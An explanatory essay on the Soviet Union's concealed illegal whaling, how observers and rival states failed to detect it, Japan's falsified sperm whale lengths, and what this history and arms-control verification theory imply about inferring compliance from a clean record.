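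Legal whaling contributed more to the collapse in some areas than in others. Clapham and colleagues attribute 22,569 of the humpbacks killed after the war in the eastern Australian and New Zealand area to the Soviet Union, and 15,577 to everyone else. Farther west, other countries killed about twice as many as the Soviet fleets. Legal hunting probably wasn't the main cause of the eastern stations' sudden failure, because they had caught their quotas almost every year until the Soviet fleets arrived in force.

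The Soviet fleets also ran short of humpbacks. Their Antarctic catch fell from 12,529 in 1960–61 to 234 in 1964–65. Ivashchenko and Clapham mention a figure of 4,489 for the later season, but this is probably a mistake, because the seasonal figures that include 234 add up to 48,702, almost exactly their overall total.

Soviet scientists wrote in a secret 1962 fleet report that the humpbacks off Australia and New Zealand were "almost completely wiped out". In 2008 researchers estimated that the eastern Australian population had recovered to 27 to 31 per cent of its original size and was growing strongly. The estimate for the islands of Oceania was only 20 to 25 per cent.

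### A few hundred right whales

The Soviet fleets killed far fewer right whales in the North Pacific, but may have done more lasting damage. Nineteenth-century whalers had nearly wiped the species out, and governments had protected it since 1935. It was beginning to recover when the big Soviet fleets arrived and killed 498 right whales between 1962 and 1964. The Soviet Union killed 681 in the North Pacific after the war but reported only 11, ten of which it took under a permit for scientific research.

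Of the 681 right whales, the fleets killed 529 in the eastern North Pacific, probably most of the population there. A 2011 study estimated that about 30 were left. Earlier whalers killed many more right whales than the Soviet fleets did, but Clapham and Ivashchenko fear that the Soviet catches may have doomed the eastern population to extinction.

### A size limit changed the wrong way

Sperm whales suffered from the false reports as well as from the hunting. Males grow much larger than females, so the IWC's minimum length of 11.6 metres made it illegal to kill most females. In 1970 and 1971 Soviet fleets killed 9,011 females and 5,725 males in the North Pacific, but reported 1,789 females and 12,290 males.

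The reported total for those two years was less than 5 per cent too low, so checking only the number of whales would have revealed little wrong. But the IWC concluded from the reports that whalers were killing too many males, when females had in fact already suffered the heavier losses. According to *Resurrecting Leviathan* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014), the IWC lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres in 1972 so that whalers would take more females.

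It is hard to say how many more females died because of this decision. The Soviet fleets had ignored the old limit, so the change probably had more effect on whalers who had obeyed it. The change was also convenient for the Soviet Union, because it made smaller females legal in the same year that foreign observers came aboard. There is no evidence that the ministry had planned this. Sperm whales breed slowly, and the loss of so many breeding females is probably still slowing the species' recovery in the North Pacific, according to Ivashchenko, Brownell and Clapham (2014) in *Distribution of Soviet catches of sperm whales Physeter macrocephalus*.

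## Why did suspicion of the whaling fleets lead to no action?

The IWC relied on Soviet sperm whale figures in 1972, although about ten years earlier its own scientific advisers had found the Soviet Antarctic data too strange to use. Rival whalers had suspected the Soviet fleets for even longer. Yet no government ever raised a formal objection at the Commission, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham.

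### What rivals and scientists noticed

In the early 1950s, whalers from other countries saw Soviet crews killing whales out of season. H. K. Salvesen, a prominent British whaler, could not persuade the others to boycott the IWC's Moscow meeting. Sidney Holt, a scientist who later advised the Commission, remembered people complaining in the corridors that Soviet factory ships hunted before the season opened, after it closed and in temperate waters. The Soviets said the fleets stopped in the tropics to train their harpooners. A sighting could show that a ship was in the wrong place, but not how many whales it killed when nobody was watching. Soviet under-reporting was also still small, so some complaints may have come from a general distrust of the Soviet Union.

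The growth of the Antarctic fleet was easier to see. For three seasons from 1959–60 the Soviet Union promised to limit its catch to 3,000 blue whale units, while the number of its fleets there rose from two to four. Two fleets could easily have caught 3,000 units. Nobody raised this officially at the IWC, perhaps because other delegations assumed that a state-owned industry could afford to waste money.

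That assumption was more reasonable than it now looks. When the five whaling countries divided the catch in 1962, the four Soviet fleets had 750 units each. Japan's seven fleets had about 707 each and Norway's seven about 686, so every major whaling country had too many ships. The Soviet position became harder to explain as the limit fell, and by 1965–66 the Soviet share, a fifth of the total, was only 900 units. Soviet officials could still have pointed out that their fleets also hunted sperm whales, which did not count towards the quota.

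Biologists had more specific evidence. They used shotguns to fire numbered steel cylinders, called Discovery marks, into living whales, so that whalers who later found a mark in a carcass could report where they had killed the whale. In 1962 the Soviet Union reported several marks from the previous Antarctic season. It said number 15898 came from a sperm whale and number 21815 from a fin whale, but the IWC's records showed that biologists had fired both into humpbacks. Clapham and Ivashchenko write that some people assumed these were copying errors.

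Graeme Chittleborough, an Australian expert on humpbacks, was less forgiving. In a 1965 paper he estimated how fast two southern populations were dying and found that the known catches could not account for the death rate. After considering other explanations, he concluded that somebody was killing large numbers illegally. He cited the two marks but did not name the country. His estimate showed that the hidden catch was large, and the marks pointed to the Soviet fleets. Together they made a good case, but nobody at the IWC pursued it. By then it was too late to save most of the humpbacks, but an inquiry might still have protected blue, right and sperm whales.

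The IWC's own advisers had meanwhile found problems throughout the Soviet data. In the early 1960s the Commission asked three independent experts, Holt, Douglas Chapman and Kenneth Radway Allen, to assess the Antarctic stocks. This Committee of Three looked at catch per unit of effort, roughly the number of whales a boat kills for a given amount of hunting, which normally falls as whales become scarcer. Average length tends to fall too, because whalers take the biggest animals first. Both fell steadily in every other country's data, but Holt recalled that the Soviet figures were "all over the place".

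At an IWC meeting, Alexei Solyanik, who commanded two of the Soviet Antarctic fleets, told Holt that the Committee "should not waste too much time" trying to make sense of the Soviet data. The Committee set aside most of the Soviet catch and effort figures and analysed the rest.

This was a sensible way to finish the assessment, which led the IWC to cut the Antarctic limit to 9,000 units for 1963–64. But it meant nobody had to explain the Soviet numbers. The Committee's final report showed a very sharp rise in humpback deaths south of Australia. In 1963 the Commission "took note" of this and gave all southern humpbacks full protection, but this could restrain only the whalers who obeyed its rules.

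### Why nobody made a formal charge

The IWC had no procedure for one member to report another's violations, and the whaling countries resisted any change that would allow observations by others. Some complaints about Soviet ships appeared in the unpublished reports of the IWC's technical and infractions committees. The IWC was still relying on self-reporting decades later, according to Science (2009).

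A determined delegation could still have spoken up. In the mid-1950s Japan's delegation gave the IWC documents proving that the *Olympic Challenger*, a factory ship owned by the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, had killed whales at forbidden times and places. But that ship operated outside the IWC, and accusing a private owner carried much less diplomatic risk than accusing the Soviet Union.

Norway came closest to accusing the Soviet Union of cheating. In 1960 Norwegian whaling companies and officials met to discuss the terms on which Norway might rejoin the convention. They had noticed that the Soviet Union kept voting against longer seasons and higher catch limits although it was building more ships. Some concluded that the Soviet Union did not obey the convention and valued it only for "imposing restrictions on their competitors". They did not say so at the IWC because they feared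 that the Soviet Union would then withdraw and that no agreement on quotas would be possible.

With hindsight, Norway had less to lose from a Soviet withdrawal than it thought, because the Soviet fleets were showing little real restraint anyway. A withdrawal would also have let the other countries stop planning around false figures. But Norway's caution is understandable. It did not know how much the Soviet fleets were hiding, and it had just seen how hard it was to agree on a catch limit while some whaling countries were outside the convention.

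The Soviet Union's voting record also made it a useful ally for governments that wanted lower catches. In the 1950s its delegates opposed opening an Antarctic whale sanctuary to hunting and criticised seven countries for objecting to a lower limit. The most visible opponent of lower catches was the Netherlands, whose scientists refused to accept that whale stocks were declining. During the talks on national shares, the Dutch turned down a bonus of 80 units and demanded 90. Governments trying to save whales had plenty of open opposition to deal with before they turned to suspected cheating.

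Other whaling countries had reason to avoid an inquiry, because any government that demanded an investigation of Soviet catches might have had to open its own records too. Norwegian whalers suspected the Japanese of killing undersized whales. In 1964 the IWC's Scientific Committee complained that whalers were reporting a suspicious number of whales at or just above the minimum lengths. The next year the Commission said that it had "massive evidence" of large-scale violations of the sperm whale limit, but did not describe the evidence or name a country.

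Suspicion could even encourage more killing. In 1959 the Japanese scientist Masaharu Nishiwaki mentioned the view that it was better to catch as many whales as possible than to leave them to the Soviet fleets. He disagreed because he believed the Soviet Union would not wipe out the whales its industry depended on.

A whaler or scientist from the Soviet fleets could have confirmed the suspicions, but the authorities made it hard for them to talk. Biologists had to sign a promise to the KGB never to release their data. Crews could go ashore in foreign ports only in small groups, each led by a party member or officer, and they had instructions on what to say if anyone asked about the catch. Yuri Mikhalev, the biologist who had complained to the fisheries minister, once remarked to his captain that the Dardanelles strait was narrow enough for a man to swim ashore. The captain replied that he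 had orders to put the ship between the swimmer and the beach and, if that failed, to run him over.

### How the observer scheme took until 1972

Norway proposed, probably in 1955, putting foreign observers on every country's factory ships, which would have avoided the need for an accusation. Procedural rules kept the proposal off the IWC's official agenda until 1957. The 1955 date comes from Ivashchenko and colleagues. Ivashchenko and Clapham give 1954, but they cite the report of the IWC's Moscow meeting, and the 1954 meeting was in Tokyo, according to *International Whaling Commission* (1955), a summary in the journal *International Organization*.

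The next delay came after Norway and the Netherlands left the convention. Between 1959 and 1961 Soviet delegates declined to join meetings about observers, saying a scheme would be "valueless" while any country whaling in the Antarctic remained outside. Alexander Ishkov, the Soviet fisheries minister and commissioner to the IWC, also said that observers on Soviet ships should come only from communist countries. After the five whaling countries signed their agreement on shares in June 1962, the Soviet Union refused to discuss observers until all five had ratified it, which took another year.

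Soviet scientists expected international observers to reduce the industry's catch. A secret report by the scientists on the *Sovetskaya Rossiya*, covering the 1961–62 season, considered what would happen if international control arrived "in the very near future". It repeated the figure from the Moscow whaling meeting that 60 per cent of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were illegal. The scientists expected all of these whales, and all humpbacks, to drop out of the catch. Humpbacks made up 43 per cent of that fleet's catch that season. The ministry could not have met its production targets without them, so it had a strong reason to delay international control.

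In 1963 the five governments agreed on draft rules for the Antarctic, the *Agreement Concerning An International Observer Scheme for Factory Ships*. Observers were to watch operations freely, check the species, sex and size of the whales, and see all records immediately. The governments then only had to put the agreement into effect.

In 1964 the Soviet Union said it would not start the observer scheme until the other whaling countries had revised the national shares of the quota. Japan had bought foreign fleets mainly to get their shares and did not want to reopen the question. It refused to discuss shares until everyone had accepted the observer rules and a catch limit for the coming season. In 1965 the Commission "strongly requested" that the scheme start as soon as possible. Soviet delegates said they were in favour, but repeated their demand about shares and added that the scheme and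 the quota must also cover land stations that caught Antarctic whales. The observer agreement expired after the 1965–66 season without coming into operation.

The Soviet Union got its new division of the catch in 1966, which raised its share from 20 to 30.5 per cent, but the observers still did not come. This suggests that the dispute over shares had been at least partly a pretext. In 1967 the Soviet delegation wanted a single scheme for ships and land stations, while the others wanted two. The IWC postponed the discussion for a year because the scheme required an amendment to the Schedule. It did not accept the scheme until 1971, and observers first went aboard in 1972. Ivashchenko and Clapham largely blame the slow amendment procedure for the last four years of delay. But the period for objections lasted only months, so the procedure cannot be the whole explanation.

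Most Soviet objections seemed reasonable. Observers would have been less useful if some whaling countries had stayed outside the scheme, and land stations did need watching. This made it hard to prove that the Soviet Union was stalling. Japan often helped delay the scheme, and other countries also found ways to avoid the issue.

The delay benefited the Soviet fleets. In the four seasons from 1968–69 to 1971–72, they took about 9,800 units in the Antarctic under a quota of less than 1,000 a season. In the last season they also killed 11,221 sperm whales, two-thirds more than the year before, perhaps because they expected it to be their last chance. In *Illegal Whaling for Humpbacks by the Soviet Union in the Antarctic, 1947-1972*, Walsh (1999) concludes that the whale populations were already severely damaged by the time the scheme began.

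### What the observers missed

The huge unrestricted catches stopped once observers were on board. In 1964–65 the Soviet Antarctic fleets had killed 1,018 protected blue whales. Researchers have found evidence of at least 17 illegal blue whale kills in the first year of the observer scheme, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. Observers probably deserve much of the credit, but there were also fewer blue whales left to kill, and in that same year the IWC replaced the blue whale unit in the Antarctic with limits for each species.

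Crews could still cheat, as the 17 blue whales show. When a catcher boat killed a forbidden whale, its crew radioed the factory ship so someone could distract the observer. In 1972 one crew member held a birthday party with vodka for his absent wife while others cut up a blue whale on deck. Ivashchenko told the magazine that crews needed only about half an hour. A foreign observer apparently had to keep watch alone day and night, whereas the national inspectors could take turns.

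Some observers also helped with the deception. Japan and the Soviet Union placed observers on each other's fleets. The Japanese observers came from the whaling industry, and Japan was buying whale meat from the Soviet fleets at sea. Clapham told *Hakai Magazine* that when crews recorded three small whales as two larger ones, an observer would ask for the "score" and the crew would answer "3-2".

*Implications of SC/61/IA 20*, a short paper for the IWC by Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues, called it a major failing of the scheme that observers came only from countries that had signed an agreement with the country they were inspecting. Those countries had an interest in the inspected country's whaling. For example, the *International Observer Scheme For Land-Based Whaling Stations In The North Atlantic Area* (1972) was an agreement between Canada, Iceland and Norway. The exchange of observers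 between Japan and the Soviet Union had a further weakness, because a Japanese observer who reported Soviet violations could expect Soviet observers to start reporting Japanese ones.

### What the Soviet records revealed about Japan

Japan did have violations to hide. Researchers had already shown that its coastal stations falsified catches, but nobody could test the figures from its factory fleets. The secret Soviet records made such a test possible because they gave the true lengths of whales that Soviet fleets had killed in the same waters.

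*What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) compares Soviet and Japanese catches of female sperm whales in the North Pacific in 1968 and 1969. The Soviet fleets killed 12,578 females, of which 824 (6.6 per cent) reached the legal minimum of 11.6 metres. Japan reported that 1,525 of its 1,568 females (97.3 per cent) did. Adjusted for the amount of hunting, Japan's reported catch of legal-sized females was up to 9.1 times the Soviet catch. *Study suggests Japan falsified whale hunting data during the 1960s* (Reed, 2015) reports that the Japanese figure was 30 times the Soviet one for part of August 1969, when fleets from both countries were working in the same area.

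In *Stretching the truth* (2016), Clapham and Ivashchenko repeated the test for the Southern Hemisphere, using records from one Soviet fleet, the *Yuri Dolgorukiy*. The table gives the lengths of female sperm whales in both countries' records before and after observers arrived.

| Female sperm whales, Southern Hemisphere | Up to 11.0 m | 11.1–11.5 m | 11.6–12.0 m | Over 12.0 m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
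| Japan, 1960–71 | 97 | 16 | 5,133 | 553 | 5,799 |
| *Yuri Dolgorukiy*, 1960–71 | 5,090 | 293 | 129 | 24 | 5,536 |
| Japan, 1972–79 | 1,125 | 388 | 131 | 21 | 1,665 |
| *Yuri Dolgorukiy*, 1972–75 | 3,321 | 661 | 155 | 16 | 4,153 |

One innocent explanation is that Japanese gunners obeyed the rule and passed over small whales. But only 2.8 per cent of the females the Soviet fleet caught before 1972 were of legal length. If that was typical, the Japanese crews would have had to pick their 5,686 legal females out of about 200,000. Both countries caught nearly all their females north of 50 degrees south, so they were probably hunting similar groups. The researchers also point out that Japan reported 37 times as many legal-sized females as the Soviet fleet, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because it compares all the Japanese fleets with a single Soviet one.

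The most convincing evidence is the cluster of whale lengths just above the legal minimum. Japan reported 5,133 females between 11.6 and 12.0 metres long, but only 16 in the half-metre below. No gunner could judge the length of a swimming whale that precisely, so someone must have changed the measurements afterwards.

After 1971 the share of females in the Japanese catch reported as longer than the old limit fell from 98.1 to 9.1 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the observers. However, the IWC lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres in the same year, so whalers no longer had to overstate the length of a ten-metre female. The fall is good evidence that the earlier lengths were false, but weak evidence of how well the observers did their job.

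Japan may also have left some kills out of its reports entirely. Ivashchenko and Clapham cite an estimate that Japanese fleets each failed to report several hundred baleen whales, mainly blue and fin, because catcher boats killed more than they needed and delivered only the largest. The total could reach thousands, still far fewer than the Soviet Union hid, but this underreporting helps to explain why Japan did not press for stricter inspection.

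### The scientists who kept the true records

The disclosure of the Soviet fraud began with a chance conversation. In 1992 Peter Best, a South African biologist, complained that he had data on too few foetuses to publish a paper about pregnancy in southern right whales. His American colleague Robert Brownell mentioned this to Alexey Yablokov, a whale biologist who was advising President Yeltsin. Yablokov offered data on several hundred foetuses. Hunting the species had been banned since 1935, so nobody should have had data on anywhere near that many.

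Late in 1993 Yablokov told a conference of marine mammal biologists in Galveston, Texas, that the Soviet Union had hunted whales illegally for three decades. About 1,500 scientists attended, according to the foreword to Berzin's *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*. Yablokov published a short account in the journal *Nature* the following year.

Most of the detailed figures came from four other biologists who had worked on the fleets: Dmitry Tormosov, Alfred Berzin, Vyacheslav Zemsky and Mikhalev. Tormosov had saved more than 57,000 of the fleets' "whale passports", forms that staff had to destroy, usually by burning, once they had analysed the data. He thought destroying them was a waste, so he smuggled them out of a fisheries ministry laboratory one page at a time and hid them in his potato cellar. Mikhalev gave copies of the true records to colleagues in other laboratories. He complained so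 much about the false data that he lost his research job.

These records let the IWC's scientists replace most of the false Soviet figures for the Southern Hemisphere. Tormosov's forms also supplied the whale lengths from the *Yuri Dolgorukiy* that later showed the Japanese lengths to be false. But for years after Yablokov's speech, scientists still assumed that Soviet data from after 1972 were reliable, because foreign observers had been on board. In 2009, Mikhalev and two colleagues told the IWC that the cheating had continued after 1972.

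## What lets a violation stay hidden, and what does a clean record prove?

The Soviet Union hid its illegal whaling for about three times as long as it hid its biological weapons programme, although any sailor on deck could see which whales the crews were killing.

| | Biological weapons | Whaling |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Scientists wanted funds, officers wanted new weapons, and both pointed to an American threat | Crews wanted bonuses and planners wanted tonnage |
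| Cover | A real civilian industry; staff who saw too much heard that the work was defensive | False catch reports |
| Who knew | About 65,000 people worked on the programme, but few officially knew its purpose and perhaps four knew everything | The crews of up to seven factory fleets, their inspectors and the fisheries ministry |
| Outward signs | Suspicious sites, and anthrax deaths in 1979 | Ships hunting out of season, too many fleets for the quota, strange data and vanishing humpbacks |
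| Time to exposure | 14 years from the treaty taking effect to the first defection (1975–89), and 17 to Yeltsin's admission | 45 years from the first illegal catches to Yablokov's speech (1948–93) |
| Who exposed it | Pasechnik, an institute director who defected, and then Alibek | Yablokov, a presidential adviser, and biologists who had kept the true records |

The whalers kept their secret for decades, although many of them shared it. They had few chances to talk to foreigners, and they earned bonuses from the illegal catch. Who talks probably matters more than how many people know, because a deckhand could have described only his own ship, while Pasechnik knew much of the weapons programme.

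Outsiders suspected cheating in both cases but greatly underestimated its scale. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, Pasechnik revealed a weapons effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Nobody at the IWC seems to have guessed how many whales were missing from the catch reports. A government that thinks a violation is small may reasonably decide it is not worth a quarrel.

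### When forbidden work looks like permitted work

Insiders exposed both violations, and two theories from political science help explain why foreign governments did not find the proof first. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the chances of controlling a technology depend partly on how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use, which they call distinguishability. Distinguishability depends on what the technology looks like, whether both uses need the same equipment, how states deploy it, and how quickly a civilian plant could switch to weapons.

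They also consider integration, or how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. If its military and commercial uses look alike, inspectors have to examine it closely. If it is also widely used, close inspection may reveal military or commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from firearms to cyber weapons. Some changed so much over time that they count as two or more cases, so there are 29 cases in all.

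| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles since 1970. Technology puts few obstacles in the way of an agreement. | 16 cases, such as warships. States can agree, but they keep inspectors out or restrict them. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology. States can sometimes agree if they accept close inspection. | 5 cases, such as cyber weapons and drones. States almost never agree. |

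Their main result is about the last group, which they call a "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement they find there is the BWC, which they consider flawed because nobody could verify it.

The history of space weapons supports the theory. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. They failed each time, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. During the last attempt, they agreed on detailed inspections of missiles, so relations between them were good enough for an agreement. The technology therefore probably explains much of the failure to limit anti-satellite weapons.

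Soviet biological weapons fit the first half of the theory very well, because the standby factories looked like civilian plants and could have switched to making weapons within months. The second half fits less well. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as having a narrow military role, while the related civilian industries are enormous. Yet they place chemical technology among the technologies that states can inspect, and modern biotechnology in the dead zone. Chemical weapons did get a treaty with inspectors, in 1993, so integration may not explain why the two differ.

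The BWC should also count somewhat against the theory, because the theory predicts no agreement and more than a hundred states signed one. The BWC suggests that governments will accept a ban they cannot check if they think the weapon is of little use to them, as Nixon's advisers did.

### What else an inspector might see

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, concentrate on the danger of letting inspectors in. In their model, one state might arm in secret while a rival watches it. The first state has no reason to cheat if

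δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is what the state would gain from a finished weapon compared with being caught and punished, λ is the chance that an attempt to build one succeeds in a given period, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. S is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance, which it withdraws if it discovers a violation. The part in brackets is the chance of discovery, where τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. δ reduces the value of anything that happens later.

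Inspections raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive, but they may also show the rival where the state is weak and how to attack it. If the rival needs more access than the state can safely give, no agreement is possible. Without this danger, an agreement is always possible in the model, because an honest state can give the rival all the access it needs.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed international inspectors even though it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996. The inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

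In the early 1930s, when governments were discussing limits on armies and air forces, Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard".

The Soviet Union, by contrast, had a violation to hide, which is enough to explain why it refused inspections. But a foreign government that saw only the refusal could not have known whether Moscow was hiding a violation, an unrelated military secret or an embarrassing weakness. Refusing inspectors is some evidence of cheating, but a government that treats it as proof can be badly wrong, as happened with Iraq.

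The model also assumes that everyone learns of a finished weapon at once, because its owner will want to use it as leverage. The Soviet Union tested about a dozen biological weapons and denied having any. When finished weapons stay secret, rivals have to rely on monitoring alone, so cheating is harder to deter than the formula suggests. A secret weapon is also useless in bargaining, which suggests that Soviet leaders never made this kind of calculation when they went ahead with the programme.

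The two theories overlap, and Vaynman co-wrote both, but they sometimes explain the same event differently. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, then limited long-range missiles in 1972 without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the missiles, which by then stood in underground silos and no longer looked like space rockets. Both changes took place within a few years, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

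### Why nobody checked the whales

Both theories are about weapons, but applied to whaling they would predict easy inspection, because an expert can tell a humpback from a fin whale on deck and a foreign observer on a factory ship would probably have learned little of military value. However, observers did not come aboard until 1972.

The illegal catches stayed hidden partly because the evidence was visible only until the crew had cut up the whale, and often in remote places. The *Sovetskaya Ukraina*'s illegal hunt of November 1966 took it from Oman to the Gulf of Kutch in western India, as Clapham and Ivashchenko recount, thousands of kilometres from the Antarctic waters where rival fleets worked. To see the evidence, someone had to be on the ship at the right moment, whereas a satellite that misses a missile silo once can find it later because the silo stays in one place for years.

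Foreigners on board may have deterred illegal catches even in the 1940s. Norwegians sailed on the *Slava* for its first two Antarctic seasons, and Ivashchenko and colleagues think this is why the illegal catches began only in 1948–49. The timing fits that explanation, but 1948–49 was also the first Antarctic season after the 1946 convention took effect, so earlier catches could not have broken it.

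The whaling countries also had little reason to look for violations. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that catches its rival cheating withdraws the rewards of the agreement. But Norway feared that an accusation would wreck the convention, and Japan had its own violations to hide. The Soviet fisheries ministry could therefore expect few consequences even if another country caught its fleets. More observers would have made detection more likely, but they would have deterred cheating only if some country had been willing to respond.

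Some arms control treaties let a member demand a special inspection of another member it suspects. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, states have not used this right when the violator had a powerful protector. The Soviet Union was powerful enough to protect itself, and no state ever lodged a formal complaint against it under the Biological Weapons Convention. A procedure that begins with an accusation is therefore likely to fail when the suspected state is dangerous to accuse.

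### What ten quiet years are worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a rival is cheating, then finds no evidence of it for ten years. How much its suspicion should fall depends on how likely it was to detect cheating in that time.

If monitoring would catch a cheat with a probability of 5 per cent each year, the chance of staying hidden for ten years is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 per cent. An honest rival would certainly produce no evidence, if there are no false alarms. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then gives the remaining chance that the rival is cheating:

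(0.2 × 0.60) ÷ (0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.13

Ten years without a detected violation reduce the estimated chance of cheating only from 20 to 13 per cent. If the yearly chance of detection were 30 per cent, it would fall to 0.7 per cent over the same period. The table also shows the results for a government that starts out thinking cheating and honesty equally likely.

| Yearly chance of catching a cheat | Chance that a cheat stays hidden for ten years | Remaining chance of cheating, starting from 20% | Remaining chance of cheating, starting from 50% |
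|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 13% | 37% |
| 10% | 35% | 8% | 26% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that another party is cheating. If it has a 30 per cent chance each year of detecting any cheating, it needs nine years without a detection to bring its suspicion below 1 per cent. With a 5 per cent yearly chance, it needs 63 years.

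The Soviet cases look more like the top row than the bottom one. Insiders told the outside world about the cheating twice in 59 years of concealment, 14 for the weapons and 45 for the whales. If that counts as being caught, the chance of it was roughly 3 per cent a year. This figure is very crude because it rests on two cases and because Soviet whaling had ended six years before Yablokov spoke.

The calculation assumes that a cheater starts at once and never stops, but a real rival can start late. The Soviet fleets cheated on a fairly small scale for a decade before their humpback catches rose sharply in 1959, so even accurate information about the early 1950s would have been a poor guide to the 1960s.

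It also assumes that each year gives a fresh chance of detection, and that the government knows what that chance is. But a good cover story may work every year for the same reason. Suppose the government thinks that a cheating rival is equally likely to face a 30 per cent chance of detection each year or to have found a perfect hiding place. Ten quiet years then reduce the government's estimate of the chance of cheating from 20 to about 11 per cent, and another century barely changes it, because quiet years only help rule out cheating that the government could have detected.

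#### When the alarm is false

Real monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance each year of producing misleading evidence, whether the rival is honest or not. An honest rival then has a 40 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm in ten years.

An alarm is also less informative than it seems. Suppose the government that began with a one-in-five suspicion gets an alarm in the first year. If its yearly chance of detecting a real violation is 5 per cent, the alarm should raise its suspicion only to 33 per cent. If the chance is 30 per cent, its suspicion should rise to 63 per cent. A government with weak monitoring therefore learns little from either silence or an alarm.

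The Sverdlovsk outbreak pointed to a real violation, while yellow rain was probably a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model but note that a high rate of them makes an agreement harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even if it complies.

Their account of Iraq also describes the opposite mistake. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. Iraq had hidden its earlier programmes so well that the lack of direct evidence did not surprise the agencies. They were right that this lack proved little, since they had a poor chance of detecting a programme. But a lack of evidence is no reason to think cheating more likely, so their confidence had to come from what they already believed about Saddam and from his obstruction of the inspectors.

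Governments have no formula for deciding how much remaining risk to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

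### The violations nobody found

The estimate of 3 per cent a year is based on a small number of cases and, more seriously, includes only violations that somebody exposed. Including states that cheated without being caught would lower the rate by an unknown amount.

The Soviet Union may stand out as a violator partly because it collapsed. Biologists could publish the true whale catches because the state that had sworn them to secrecy no longer existed. Had it survived, the IWC might still be using the falsified figures. Other governments that broke agreements may have escaped exposure because they lasted longer.

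Luck also played a large part in exposing the cheating. A chance remark about whale foetuses led to the release of the Soviet records, and without it Japan's factory fleets might still have a clean record too.

Recent cheating is especially likely to be missing from the historical record. If a hidden programme typically lasts 14 years or more before an insider reveals it, one that began in 2015 would still look like compliance today. The smaller number of known recent cases is therefore not good evidence that modern governments cheat less than the Soviet Union did.

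Selection can also make cheating look more common than it is. Historians are drawn to spectacular violations and have little to write about when a state keeps a treaty for fifty years. The two Soviet cases prove that a government can hide a huge violation for a long time, but they can't show what share of agreements governments break.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Under this Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, they watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

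The Soviet government accepted these inspectors while it was hiding dozens of biological weapons sites. So, at least by the late 1980s, general Soviet secrecy cannot fully explain why the BWC had no inspections.

The negotiators needed two attempts to find a form of inspection that both sides could accept. Between 1980 and 1983 the United States proposed inspections at any missile site at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

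In the second round, which began in 1985, the Americans suggested watching a single production plant. They also devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were mostly protecting waste and incompetence, so inspections might embarrass the armed forces but would do little to weaken them.

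In *Trust but Quantify* (2026), Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The INF Treaty scored about 54 and the BWC about 19. The researchers did the scoring at a two-day workshop and chose the weights themselves, so small differences mean little, but the gap between these two treaties is large. The scores measure what a treaty provides for, not how many cheats its inspectors would catch.

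On average, agreements on more dangerous weapons scored only 14 points higher than the others. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores mainly to politics, because the two superpowers had equal reason and equal ability to demand access from each other. This is a useful correction to theories based on technology. The BWC was hard to verify partly because fermenters have both civilian and weapons uses, and partly because its many members had very different worries.

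Ten years without a detected violation at Votkinsk were much stronger evidence of compliance than ten such years under the BWC, because inspectors at the gate would very probably have caught a banned missile leaving. But that evidence covered only the one factory. The American negotiators understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations elsewhere, and accepted the risk.

The record also covered only the years when inspectors were there. The treaty ended inspections after a fixed period to limit how much each side could learn about the other, and the Americans left Votkinsk in 2001. In 2014 the US government accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

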